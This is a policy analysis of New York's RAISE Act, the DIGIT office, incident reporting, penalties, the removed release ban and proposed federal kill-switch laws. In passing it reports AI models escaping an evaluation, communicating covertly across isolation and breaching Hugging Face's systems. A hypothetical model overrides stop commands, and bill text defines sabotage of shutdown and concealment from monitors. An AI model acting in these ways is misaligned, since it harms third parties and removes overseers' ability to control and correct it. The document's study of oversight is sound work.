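California's reporting deadline is five times as long as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says that California's period runs from the discovery of an incident, with a 24-hour limit when death is imminent. New York's period may also start earlier, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. In practice, a company will have to meet New York's deadline for any incident that both laws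 cover.

A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to act while an incident is still going on, but they will also receive reports from companies that do not yet understand what happened. Amended reports help with this, but under the act a developer "may" file one and is not required to. A company could send a vague first report on time and leave it uncorrected unless DIGIT asked for more.

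The Illinois audits address a different weakness, which is that in New York a developer assesses its own models, summarizes the results and decides whether it has followed its framework. An outside auditor could check those conclusions against the company's records. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California may be moving in the same direction through other laws. AI Central's newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills creating a state framework for independent AI auditing. In New York, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research done by AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

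### What the public will see

Anyone will be able to read the frameworks and transparency reports on the developers' websites, but developers can redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act does not expressly entitle DIGIT to see the unredacted version, although DIGIT could write a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

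Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to DIGIT, which can share them with other agencies. Both are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but the exemption for the summaries contains an apparent drafting error. It refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could try to use the mistake to obtain a summary, though a court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention, and the information law's exception for trade secrets might protect much of the content.

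Keeping incident reports confidential prevents other developers from learning from them and outsiders from checking whether the state responded well. The argument for confidentiality is that companies will be more candid if their reports will not appear in the news or help an attacker find a weakness. That argument is strong for technical details but much weaker for the fact that an incident happened.

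Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same system as developers. An employee, a customer or a company whose systems a model had attacked could file a report. DIGIT must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so it could leave a public report unread. An outsider will also find it hard to explain why an event meets the legal definition, since the developer usually holds the evidence.

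From January 1, 2028, the act requires DIGIT to send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, which WRFA described as public. The report must include anonymized and combined information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, and any changes to the law that it recommends. With so few companies on the register, DIGIT may struggle to say much about an incident without revealing whose model was involved. An incident in January 2027 could stay out of public view for almost a year unless the developer or a victim disclosed it, as Hugging Face did in July.

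## The DIGIT office and its first full-time hire

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes "the office" responsible for receiving and reviewing reports and writing rules. It defines this only as an office within DFS that reports to the department's superintendent and implements the law, and doesn't mention DIGIT by name. Gounardes introduced that text on January 6, 2026. A week later, in her State of the State address, Hochul proposed DIGIT as an office with a much broader role.

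### How the two offices became one

The New York Governor's Office (2026) called DIGIT a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" in the policy book that accompanied the address. DIGIT would devise new ways to keep New Yorkers safe online and make enforcement consistent. The proposal appeared in a chapter on consumers and workers, alongside plans to register data brokers, label AI-generated content and ban some deepfakes before elections. The chapter mentioned regulating frontier developers only briefly, in a list of laws that also covered children's social media and companion chatbots.

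Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported on the day of the speech that DIGIT would oversee the state's AI regulations from within DFS. By summer, the governor's office was calling the RAISE Act DIGIT's first task. The act requires an office within DFS but doesn't name it, and Hochul in effect gave that role to DIGIT, which she was already planning. DFS must keep an office for this work even if the rest of DIGIT's remit changes.

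The supervisory fee can cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so DIGIT would need other money to regulate data brokers or chatbots. If a DIGIT lawyer spent three days a week on frontier developers and two on children's apps, DFS could charge the developers for only three-fifths of that lawyer's salary.

It is also unclear how independent DIGIT will be. Kaitlin Asrow (2026), then the acting superintendent of DFS, described it as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" in testimony to the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, two weeks before the rewrite passed its second chamber. But the act puts the office inside DFS and under the superintendent, who could presumably overrule DIGIT in a disagreement about an incident.

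### Why a financial regulator runs it

DFS regulates banks and insurers, so it is an odd place to report an AI model that has escaped its developer's control. The June 2025 bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which has a more obvious connection to weapons and cyberattacks.

The case for DFS is that it has supervised a fast-moving technology before. Asrow ran its oversight of cryptocurrency firms before she became acting superintendent in October 2025. She told legislators that the team had tripled under her leadership and that the state had collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. In 2024 she developed guidance on AI in insurance pricing, cybersecurity and customer service at cryptocurrency firms. The department's cybersecurity regulation already gives financial companies 72 hours to report many kinds of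 cyber incident, the same period the RAISE Act gives AI developers.

This experience helps mainly with procedure. DFS staff know how to run a filing system, follow up on late reports and keep companies' information confidential. But an official who can tell whether an insurer's pricing model treats customers fairly may not be able to judge whether a frontier model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. DFS also learns about banks by examining them, but the RAISE Act does not provide for examinations of AI developers.

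Tech:NYC (2026), a technology trade group, welcomed the proposal, calling DIGIT "forward-thinking" and saying it would provide the clear and consistent framework that businesses need. Companies often prefer one regulator to several, and in January DIGIT had no staff and had made no requests of companies.

### Marc Gilman's appointment

Gilman is DIGIT's deputy director, and his job is to oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act, Spangler reported. Spangler's article also calls DIGIT "Gilman's office", although a deputy normally has a director above him. Hochul introduced Gilman as the first full-time hire, so DIGIT had not yet recruited a full-time director. The act itself provides for no head other than the superintendent.

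Gilman has spent years helping companies satisfy regulators like the one he now works for. He came from Theta Lake, a company in Santa Barbara, California, where he was general counsel and head of compliance. Spangler describes it as an AI security company. Its software helps businesses record and check their employees' video calls and messages. Regulators require banks and brokers to keep such records. Gilman also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School as an adjunct.

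Hiring a compliance lawyer first, rather than a machine-learning specialist, was probably the right choice for the first few months. DIGIT has to register companies, decide what counts as a material change to a filing, draft rules and judge whether events fit the act's definitions, and most of that is legal work.

DIGIT will urgently need technical staff when the first full set of quarterly risk summaries arrives, by April 30, 2027. If a summary describes a model failing to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in ten attempts, a specialist would want to know whether the testers had turned off the model's safeguards, what tools the model had, and whether it might have succeeded in a thousand attempts. Without someone who knows to ask those questions, DIGIT could easily be reassured by a weak test.

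The announcement came eight months after Hochul proposed DIGIT and 102 days before the law takes effect, so Gilman started with little time to spare. The state's reported budget of $10.4 million for carrying out the act leaves room for many more hires. If each employee cost $200,000 a year in salary and benefits, the whole sum would pay for 52 people. Computers, outside experts and a share of the department's overheads would reduce that number. Even 30 people would be a lot for processing forms from a handful of companies, but DIGIT would have to compete with those companies to hire anyone able to evaluate a frontier model.

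### What happens to an incident report

Birch, the hypothetical laboratory whose model overrode commands to stop a warehouse truck, had until 4 p.m. on a Saturday to report the worker's injury. DIGIT must review the report, but the act does not set a deadline for the review or require anyone to be on duty on weekends. If Birch filed at 3:55 p.m., an official might not read the report until Monday morning. The act does not require DIGIT to reply to Birch, investigate the accident or reach a conclusion about it.

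DIGIT then decides whether to send the report to other government bodies, taking into account factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate. It must at least consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue developers. For Birch's truck, another sensible recipient would be the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which deals with workplace accidents. DIGIT may also weigh the risk that sharing the report would expose trade secrets or weaken a company's cybersecurity.

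All of this is discretionary, even in an emergency, because the 24-hour deadline for warning an authority applies only to developers. If officials read on Monday that other trucks were still ignoring commands, they would surely call someone, but the RAISE Act would not require them to.

The summaries of risk from internal use need more careful handling. DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to restrict them to authorized staff and protect them from unauthorized access. Over time, its files could describe the dangerous abilities of unreleased models at every large developer. By breaking into DIGIT, a foreign intelligence service could get information it would otherwise have to steal from each company separately.

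### The annual report

The act requires DIGIT to send an annual report, beginning January 1, 2028, to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two legislative technology committees. It does not require DIGIT to publish the report, but a journalist could probably get a copy on request, because the exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law cover incident reports and risk summaries but not the annual report. The first deadline is uncertain, because "beginning" on January 1 could mean that the report is due that day or at some point in 2028.

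The report could be more useful than a count of incidents because DIGIT may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, including events outside the act's definition of a critical safety incident. If models broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, DIGIT could describe the episode and recommend that the legislature make such breaches reportable. It would have to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

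### The power to write rules

DIGIT may adopt the rules it needs to implement the act and may consider new reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. This power is broad but probably does not extend to setting safety standards. DIGIT could very likely require developers to disclose how many days outside evaluators spent testing each model. A rule requiring every developer to hire an outside evaluator would be much harder to defend in court, because it goes beyond reporting. Gounardes's separate bill for annual independent reviews also suggests that legislators think audits need a new law.

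Binding rules are unlikely before the first filings. The power to make them takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027, and New York normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation. A rule proposed on Monday, January 4 is therefore unlikely to be final before March. Until then, developers have the statute, the registration form and DFS guidance, such as the 30-day deadline for quarterly summaries. DFS can change guidance much faster than a regulation, but a company that ignored guidance would have a better chance of defending itself in court than one that violated a regulation.

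DIGIT can also write rules that let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's. The standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter, and it can come from a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that chose this option would notify DIGIT and send it a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reported to federal authorities. Breaking the federal standard would then also violate the RAISE Act. If the standard later became too weak, DIGIT would have to withdraw the option.

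Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California and Illinois have similar provisions, written in anticipation of federal regulation that Congress had not yet enacted. New York's version covers only incident reports. A developer that used it would still have to register, publish its framework and submit quarterly summaries.

### Whether DIGIT can check what companies tell it

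The act gives DIGIT no express right to enter a developer's offices, demand its test records, interview its engineers or try out an unreleased model. It can still send questions to a company's registered contacts and compare the company's documents. If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every model before the company uses it extensively, but its next quarterly summary mentions only tests by its own staff, DIGIT could ask about the difference and refer the matter to the attorney general if the answer was poor. DIGIT can catch careless companies this way more easily than dishonest ones. If the summary falsely stated that outside experts had tested the model and found nothing, the documents would agree, and DIGIT would have no express right to see the experts' report.

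A developer that lied in this way could be penalized only if someone discovered the lie. An employee is the most likely person to discover it, but the act gives employees no whistleblower protection.

### The evaluation center at Binghamton University

Outside researchers may supply some of the technical skill that DIGIT lacks. On November 10, 2026, the day the registration portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Private donors gave $30 million, the largest academic gift in the university's history, and SUNY added $25 million in capital funding. The center will study whether AI systems are secure and whether they can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and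 Research* (2026).

An earlier article in Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported that the university still had to recruit faculty and staff for the center and planned to look for temporary space over the summer. The center may be able to use the shared computers of Empire AI, the state's research consortium, since SUNY described it as working alongside them.

Even with enough computing power, the center would need a developer's cooperation to measure what a private model could do without its safeguards, which was the purpose of the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Without that cooperation, its researchers can run a model on their own machines if the developer has published the weights, and they can test a commercial chatbot by paying for access like any other customer. Paid access is enough to find out whether a user can trick the chatbot into giving dangerous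 instructions.

The Paypers reported that the center will also work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Unless DIGIT writes a rule requiring companies to submit full copies, the center will have to work from the published versions, which may be redacted.

DIGIT might be able to show the center filings that the public doesn't see. The act lets DIGIT send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", and a research center at a state university arguably qualifies. If so, DIGIT could get expert opinions on these filings without hiring every expert. Developers would probably object, since academics are used to publishing what they learn and sometimes later work for competitors. DIGIT would at least need strict rules about who at the center could open the files.

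### A proposal to share reports with other states

Three days after Hochul's announcement, the legal website Lawfare published Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). Narayan proposed that New York share confidential safety reports from DIGIT's files with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

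Narayan worries that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model reaches the public, because laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. He cites the Hugging Face breach as an example and adds that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Without reports on internal models, state officials might learn of such behavior only after an attack.

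The idea seems legally sound. The act does not limit "other governmental entities" to New York agencies, so DIGIT appears free to send a report to California or Ohio. Putting DIGIT inside a financial regulator also has an unexpected advantage, because DFS already exchanges confidential information about companies with its counterparts in other states.

Sharing would be valuable even to a state with its own AI law, such as California, because New York's reporting deadline is shorter. If both periods began at the same moment and a developer took all the time each law allowed, New York could warn California 12 days before the developer had to.

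The officials who need the reports may not use the platform. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which is not a financial regulator. States without an AI law may have no agency responsible for reading such reports, so New York would have to find someone in each one who could understand a risk summary and keep it secret.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because New York's exemption from public-records requests does not bind other states. A copy sent to Ohio would be subject to Ohio's rules, and a journalist there might obtain a document that New York had refused to release. DIGIT could share only with states that have suitable exemptions, or send short warnings instead of full reports. Otherwise, developers that expected 50 states to read their quarterly summaries would have a strong reason to put less in them.

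## Penalties, and the power the final law left out

DIGIT can fine a company only for problems with its registration. Every other penalty under the RAISE Act requires a lawsuit by the attorney general, Letitia James. Section 1427 of the New York State Senate's text lets her office ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on the severity of the violation.

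### What the attorney general can sue over

Four kinds of conduct by a large frontier developer qualify:

- failing to publish a document, or send it to the state, in the form the act requires
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework

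Section 1427 does not cover smaller frontier developers. Alder, the hypothetical start-up with $420 million in revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If it kept the incident secret, it would break the law, but James could not seek a penalty under the act.

It is also unclear how a court would count violations. Suppose a large developer sends DIGIT none of the four quarterly summaries due in a year. If each missing summary is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in all. The developer would argue that it committed a single continuing violation and owes at most $1 million.

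These are small sums for the companies involved. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, about the smallest that James can sue, takes in $3 million in a little over two days. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, or $3 million about every four minutes. A fine that size is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a major model a month early. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, because the state could demand internal documents and question engineers under oath.

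Members of the public cannot sue under the act, which creates no "private right of action". The act leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, for example. The developer could argue that someone else, such as a criminal who misused the model, was responsible.

### James's preparations

On September 17, four days before Hochul's press conference, James urged workers to report dangerous or possibly illegal conduct at AI companies, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026). Her alert directed them to a confidential online portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists other laws her office said it could use, including New York's data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. The hacking law may not cover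 a case like the Hugging Face breach, because it generally applies to intentional access and OpenAI said it had not intended its models to escape.

The RAISE Act, unlike California's law, does not protect employees who report dangers through the portal. An earlier version of the bill barred large developers from retaliating against such employees, with penalties of up to $10,000 payable to the employee, but the version that passed in June 2025 no longer included this protection. Hochul's later rewrite borrowed much of California's wording but left out its whistleblower rules. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, gives some protection to people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, though an engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California's law.

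On November 17, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will give technical help to investigators in other divisions. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that its incoming leader is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel for the division. The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), which added that James was still hiring lawyers for it.

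The unit can investigate in ways that DIGIT cannot. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which long predates the RAISE Act, lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when she suspects a business of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. She can also ask a court to order the business to stop the conduct.

### What the rewrite removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant a disaster above a certain size caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

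The March 2026 rewrite deleted the ban. The nearest provision in the final law requires a large developer to describe how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model, but leaves that decision to the developer.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
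| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer chooses and describes its own |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders | "Injunctive or declaratory relief" | Not mentioned |
| Size of disaster | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

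An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Removing the injunction clause mattered more to the largest companies than lowering the fines. Alphabet takes in $30 million in about 40 minutes, but an order to withdraw its newest model could cost it far more.

The ban also covered more than public releases, because the June bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for uses such as training and testing. The ban could therefore have applied to a company like Birch, the hypothetical laboratory whose model plans deliveries for its parent group.

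The ban may have been in effect for about a week. The original bill was set to take effect on the 90th day after Hochul signed it, March 19, 2026. She signed the rewrite, which postponed that date, on March 27.

The final law also narrowed incident reporting. The June bill covered the theft of model weights, or a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone had been hurt. Under that bill, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that its models' break-in at Hugging Face was not reportable.

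### A company that tells the truth and releases the model anyway

Cedar, a third hypothetical developer, has revenue of $2 billion and is about to release a chatbot. Its tests show that the model can guide an untrained person through most of the work of making a biological weapon, and that users can get past its safeguards in one in 20 attempts. Cedar's framework allows releasing such a model if the chief executive approves it in writing, and she does. Cedar publishes the test results, states that the risk of a mass-casualty attack is serious, and puts the chatbot on sale the same day.

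Under the June bill, James could have argued that the risk was unreasonable, sought up to $10 million and asked a court to make Cedar withdraw the chatbot. Cedar has not violated the final law, because it published its documents, told the truth and followed its framework.

If Cedar's framework had promised never to release a model with that ability, the release would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Cedar could still avoid the penalty by loosening the framework first, since it has 30 days to publish and justify the change.

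Edwards wrote that companies now need only provide a warning in their safety plans. That is a fair description of the change, although the final law does not use the word "warning". Cedar would have to summarize its risk assessments in a transparency report, but its chatbot would not need to display a notice.

James might well have lost the case under the June bill. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and Cedar could have argued that the chatbot's value to medical research outweighed the danger. Any deaths would also have required a human attacker. Harm caused that way counted only if Cedar's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it, the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If Cedar had posted the model's weights online, a court order might have come too late, because anyone with a copy could keep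 running it.

The final law has no such conditions. It covers a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster, a standard the Future of Privacy Forum describes as broad. The rewrite therefore widened some of the risks that developers must assess and disclose, but removed the state's power to block a release because of them.

### Why Hochul wanted the change

Hochul's stated reason was consistency with California. She wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) also supported the alignment, calling it "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states.

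The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that California's law had no release ban. Consistency with that law is a real benefit, but it does not fully explain why New York dropped the ban. The final law still differs from California's on reporting deadlines, registration and fees, so Hochul was willing to accept some differences. A ban on releases would have interfered with the companies' business far more than any of those.

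Hochul initially treated her near-copy of the California law as her best offer, and talks seemed to stall, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors then won several changes, some as small as a single verb. For example, Hochul's draft asked developers to explain how they "approach" risks, while the final law requires them to explain how they "handle" them. State Senator Andrew Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". Assemblymember Alex Bores said they had proved California's law was "merely a first step" and not a ceiling on AI safety.

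In their December release, the sponsors listed the $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations among the law's improvements on California's. The maximum is higher than California's, but it is a tenth of what the sponsors' own bill had provided.

When that bill passed in June 2025, one supporter said it held companies "to even less than what they promised", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. If so, the ban would have placed little extra burden on careful developers. Its main value would have been to stop a company from abandoning a voluntary promise once a competitor moved ahead.

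### A reversal or a first step

Edwards's charge of an "about-face" fits how Hochul's politics changed during 2026. In WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), Campbell, a reporter who covers Hochul, said she had once been more of an AI champion but became a skeptic as public opinion shifted. In May she said that a full moratorium on data centers was not under discussion, but about two months later she ordered one and then promoted it heavily in her reelection campaign. On November 24 she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots.

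Hochul may instead have accepted a modest law in order to build on it later. Two of her statements in September support this reading. WRFA reported that she promised to explore additions, and World Journal reported that when asked on September 21 whether she regretted the rewrite, she replied indirectly that the law could be stronger. In November she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

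Her decisions have been less consistent than either reading suggests. On November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul said the bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections, because it also covered artistic works that nobody expects to be factual. Her objection is reasonable, but the veto shows that she will still side with the industry on some bills.

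Calling the law a first step is more convincing coming from Bores than from Hochul, because Bores wanted the release ban and settled for what he could get, whereas Hochul negotiated to remove it from the bill on her desk. Her tone has changed since then, but by early December she had not publicly proposed restoring the ban.

### Whether New York can stop a dangerous model

The RAISE Act does not expressly let anyone order a developer to withdraw a model or stop training one. By contrast, New York's law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user, lets the attorney general seek an injunction as well as penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. An operator that broke that law for 67 days could owe more than the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation.

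The ban on operating while unregistered comes closest to a power to stop a model. If Cedar had never registered, it would be breaking the law, and James could try to use section 63(12) of the Executive Law to get a court order against it, in addition to the daily fine. But Cedar could end the violation by filing the form and paying its share of the supervisory fee. DIGIT cannot refuse or suspend a registration on safety grounds, so the same chatbot could be back online the next day.

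James might also use section 63(12) against a developer that broke its own framework. If Cedar had promised to withdraw any model that helped someone build a weapon, and then refused, she could ask a court to enforce the promise. Cedar would reply that the legislature had deliberately taken injunctions out of the bill. James would point to section 1424, which says the act does not limit remedies under existing law. She would have a reasonable argument, but no court has had a chance to rule on it.

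Older laws may help once a model has caused harm. Legal 500 reported that a few states had sued or were considering suing over AI agents that intruded into other organizations' websites. It also said that states had generally relied on consumer protection laws when AI caused harm. Cedar's chatbot has not hurt anyone yet. As long as Cedar stays registered, tells the truth and follows its permissive framework, New York cannot use the RAISE Act to take the chatbot offline.

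## What Hochul said about a kill switch, and the bills that propose one

According to World Journal, Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch on September 21 as something for New York to study, because AI was becoming harder to predict. Clark reported in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (2026) that she said the state could consider the idea next. Edwards quoted a more general reason for adding to the law: "This technology is changing at warp speed."

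That is a weak commitment, because Hochul did not present a bill, set a date for finishing the study, or assign the work to DIGIT or any other body. She also left open whether New York needs a kill switch at all. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had gone further three days earlier by ordering two state agencies to recommend by November 16 how the law could require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

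By early December, Hochul had announced no findings and proposed no legislation on the subject. Her next obvious opportunity is the State of the State address in January 2027. Wilson reported on November 24 a promise that AI regulation would be a key topic of the speech, but that could mean anything from children's apps to frontier models.

Legislators passed a moratorium on new data centers, and Hochul ordered a milder version herself, as WAMC noted. She could respond to a strong kill switch bill in the same way, by offering a narrower one.

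### A duty on developers and a power for the government

People use "kill switch" to mean either a duty on developers to keep a working way to shut their models down or a government's power to order a shutdown.

The hypothetical company Cedar sells a chatbot that can help people make biological weapons. If New York imposed only the duty to build shutdown controls, Cedar's chief executive would decide whether to use them. If the state instead created only the power to order a shutdown, officials could use it, but Cedar might have no quick way to turn the chatbot off.

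The RAISE Act contains neither kind of kill switch, although a large developer may choose to include a shutdown procedure in its framework. There was also no federal requirement in July 2026, when two members of Congress proposed one, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report. DIGIT's power to write rules mainly covers reporting and publication, so New York would almost certainly need a new law for either kind.

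### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23. The bill includes both the duty and the power, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would oversee both through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The details below come from the draft that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

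The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current American cloud prices. The chip in the earlier example, running at 40 percent of full speed, would need about 69 million hours to perform the 10^26 operations in New York's definition. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, so the two thresholds would cover roughly the same models. But the federal threshold depends on market prices. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same training run would cost about $70 million and the federal bill would no longer cover it, though New York's fixed threshold still would.

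A company must also offer the system to third parties, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This federal test is narrower than New York's, which counts revenue from any business. It would exclude Birch, the laboratory whose model only plans deliveries for its parent group. If "such technology" in the draft means a single system, the test might also exclude a company's newest model, which would have earned nothing the year before. DHS could correct this, because the bill requires DHS to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year.

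Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The sponsors' summary in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) also says that developers must be able to throttle, or slow down, a model. But the draft only requires DHS to consider mandating throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling a single capability or moving users to an earlier version of the model.

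DHS could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
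- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below the 50 deaths and $1 billion in New York's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model hid its activity from the software that monitors it, DHS could act before anyone was hurt.

Even so, DHS could not issue an order until an incident occurred, however alarming Cedar's test results were. The bill would therefore not replace the release ban that Hochul's rewrite removed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents the law covers, but the draft fixes that list and lets the agency decide which companies and technology are covered.

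The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach either, although its sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation. DHS could reply that the test ended when the models reached another company's live systems, since the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that phrase. The second model was also an unreleased research system.

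The mismatch arose because Lieu and Moran wrote the draft before the intrusion that made it famous became public. The draft is dated July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

### How a federal order would work

Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending a few accounts to shutting down a whole model. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review and send a report to Congress.

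Suppose DHS ordered Cedar to shut down its chatbot at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Cedar would have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask DHS to reconsider. If it used all of that time, DHS would have until the following Monday to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The chatbot would have to stay off throughout. Cedar could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiration date for an order and does not require DHS to lift it once the danger has passed.

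Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS, the only department that could order a shutdown. That is a long time for an emergency power, though DHS might learn about an incident sooner from a victim or the press. New York's deadline is 72 hours, so the state would often receive a report before DHS, but only for incidents that meet its narrower definition.

The penalties are much larger than New York's. After notice and a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Cedar takes in about $5.5 million a day, so the fine for defying an order could be more than three times its daily revenue. DHS could also refer a violation to the Justice Department, which could sue. Minor violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

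In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress convenes in January. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to promote it by then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18, and their party will control the House.

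### California's vetoed bill of 2024

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Michigan Public (2024) described the kill switch as a precaution in case someone misused a system or it went rogue.

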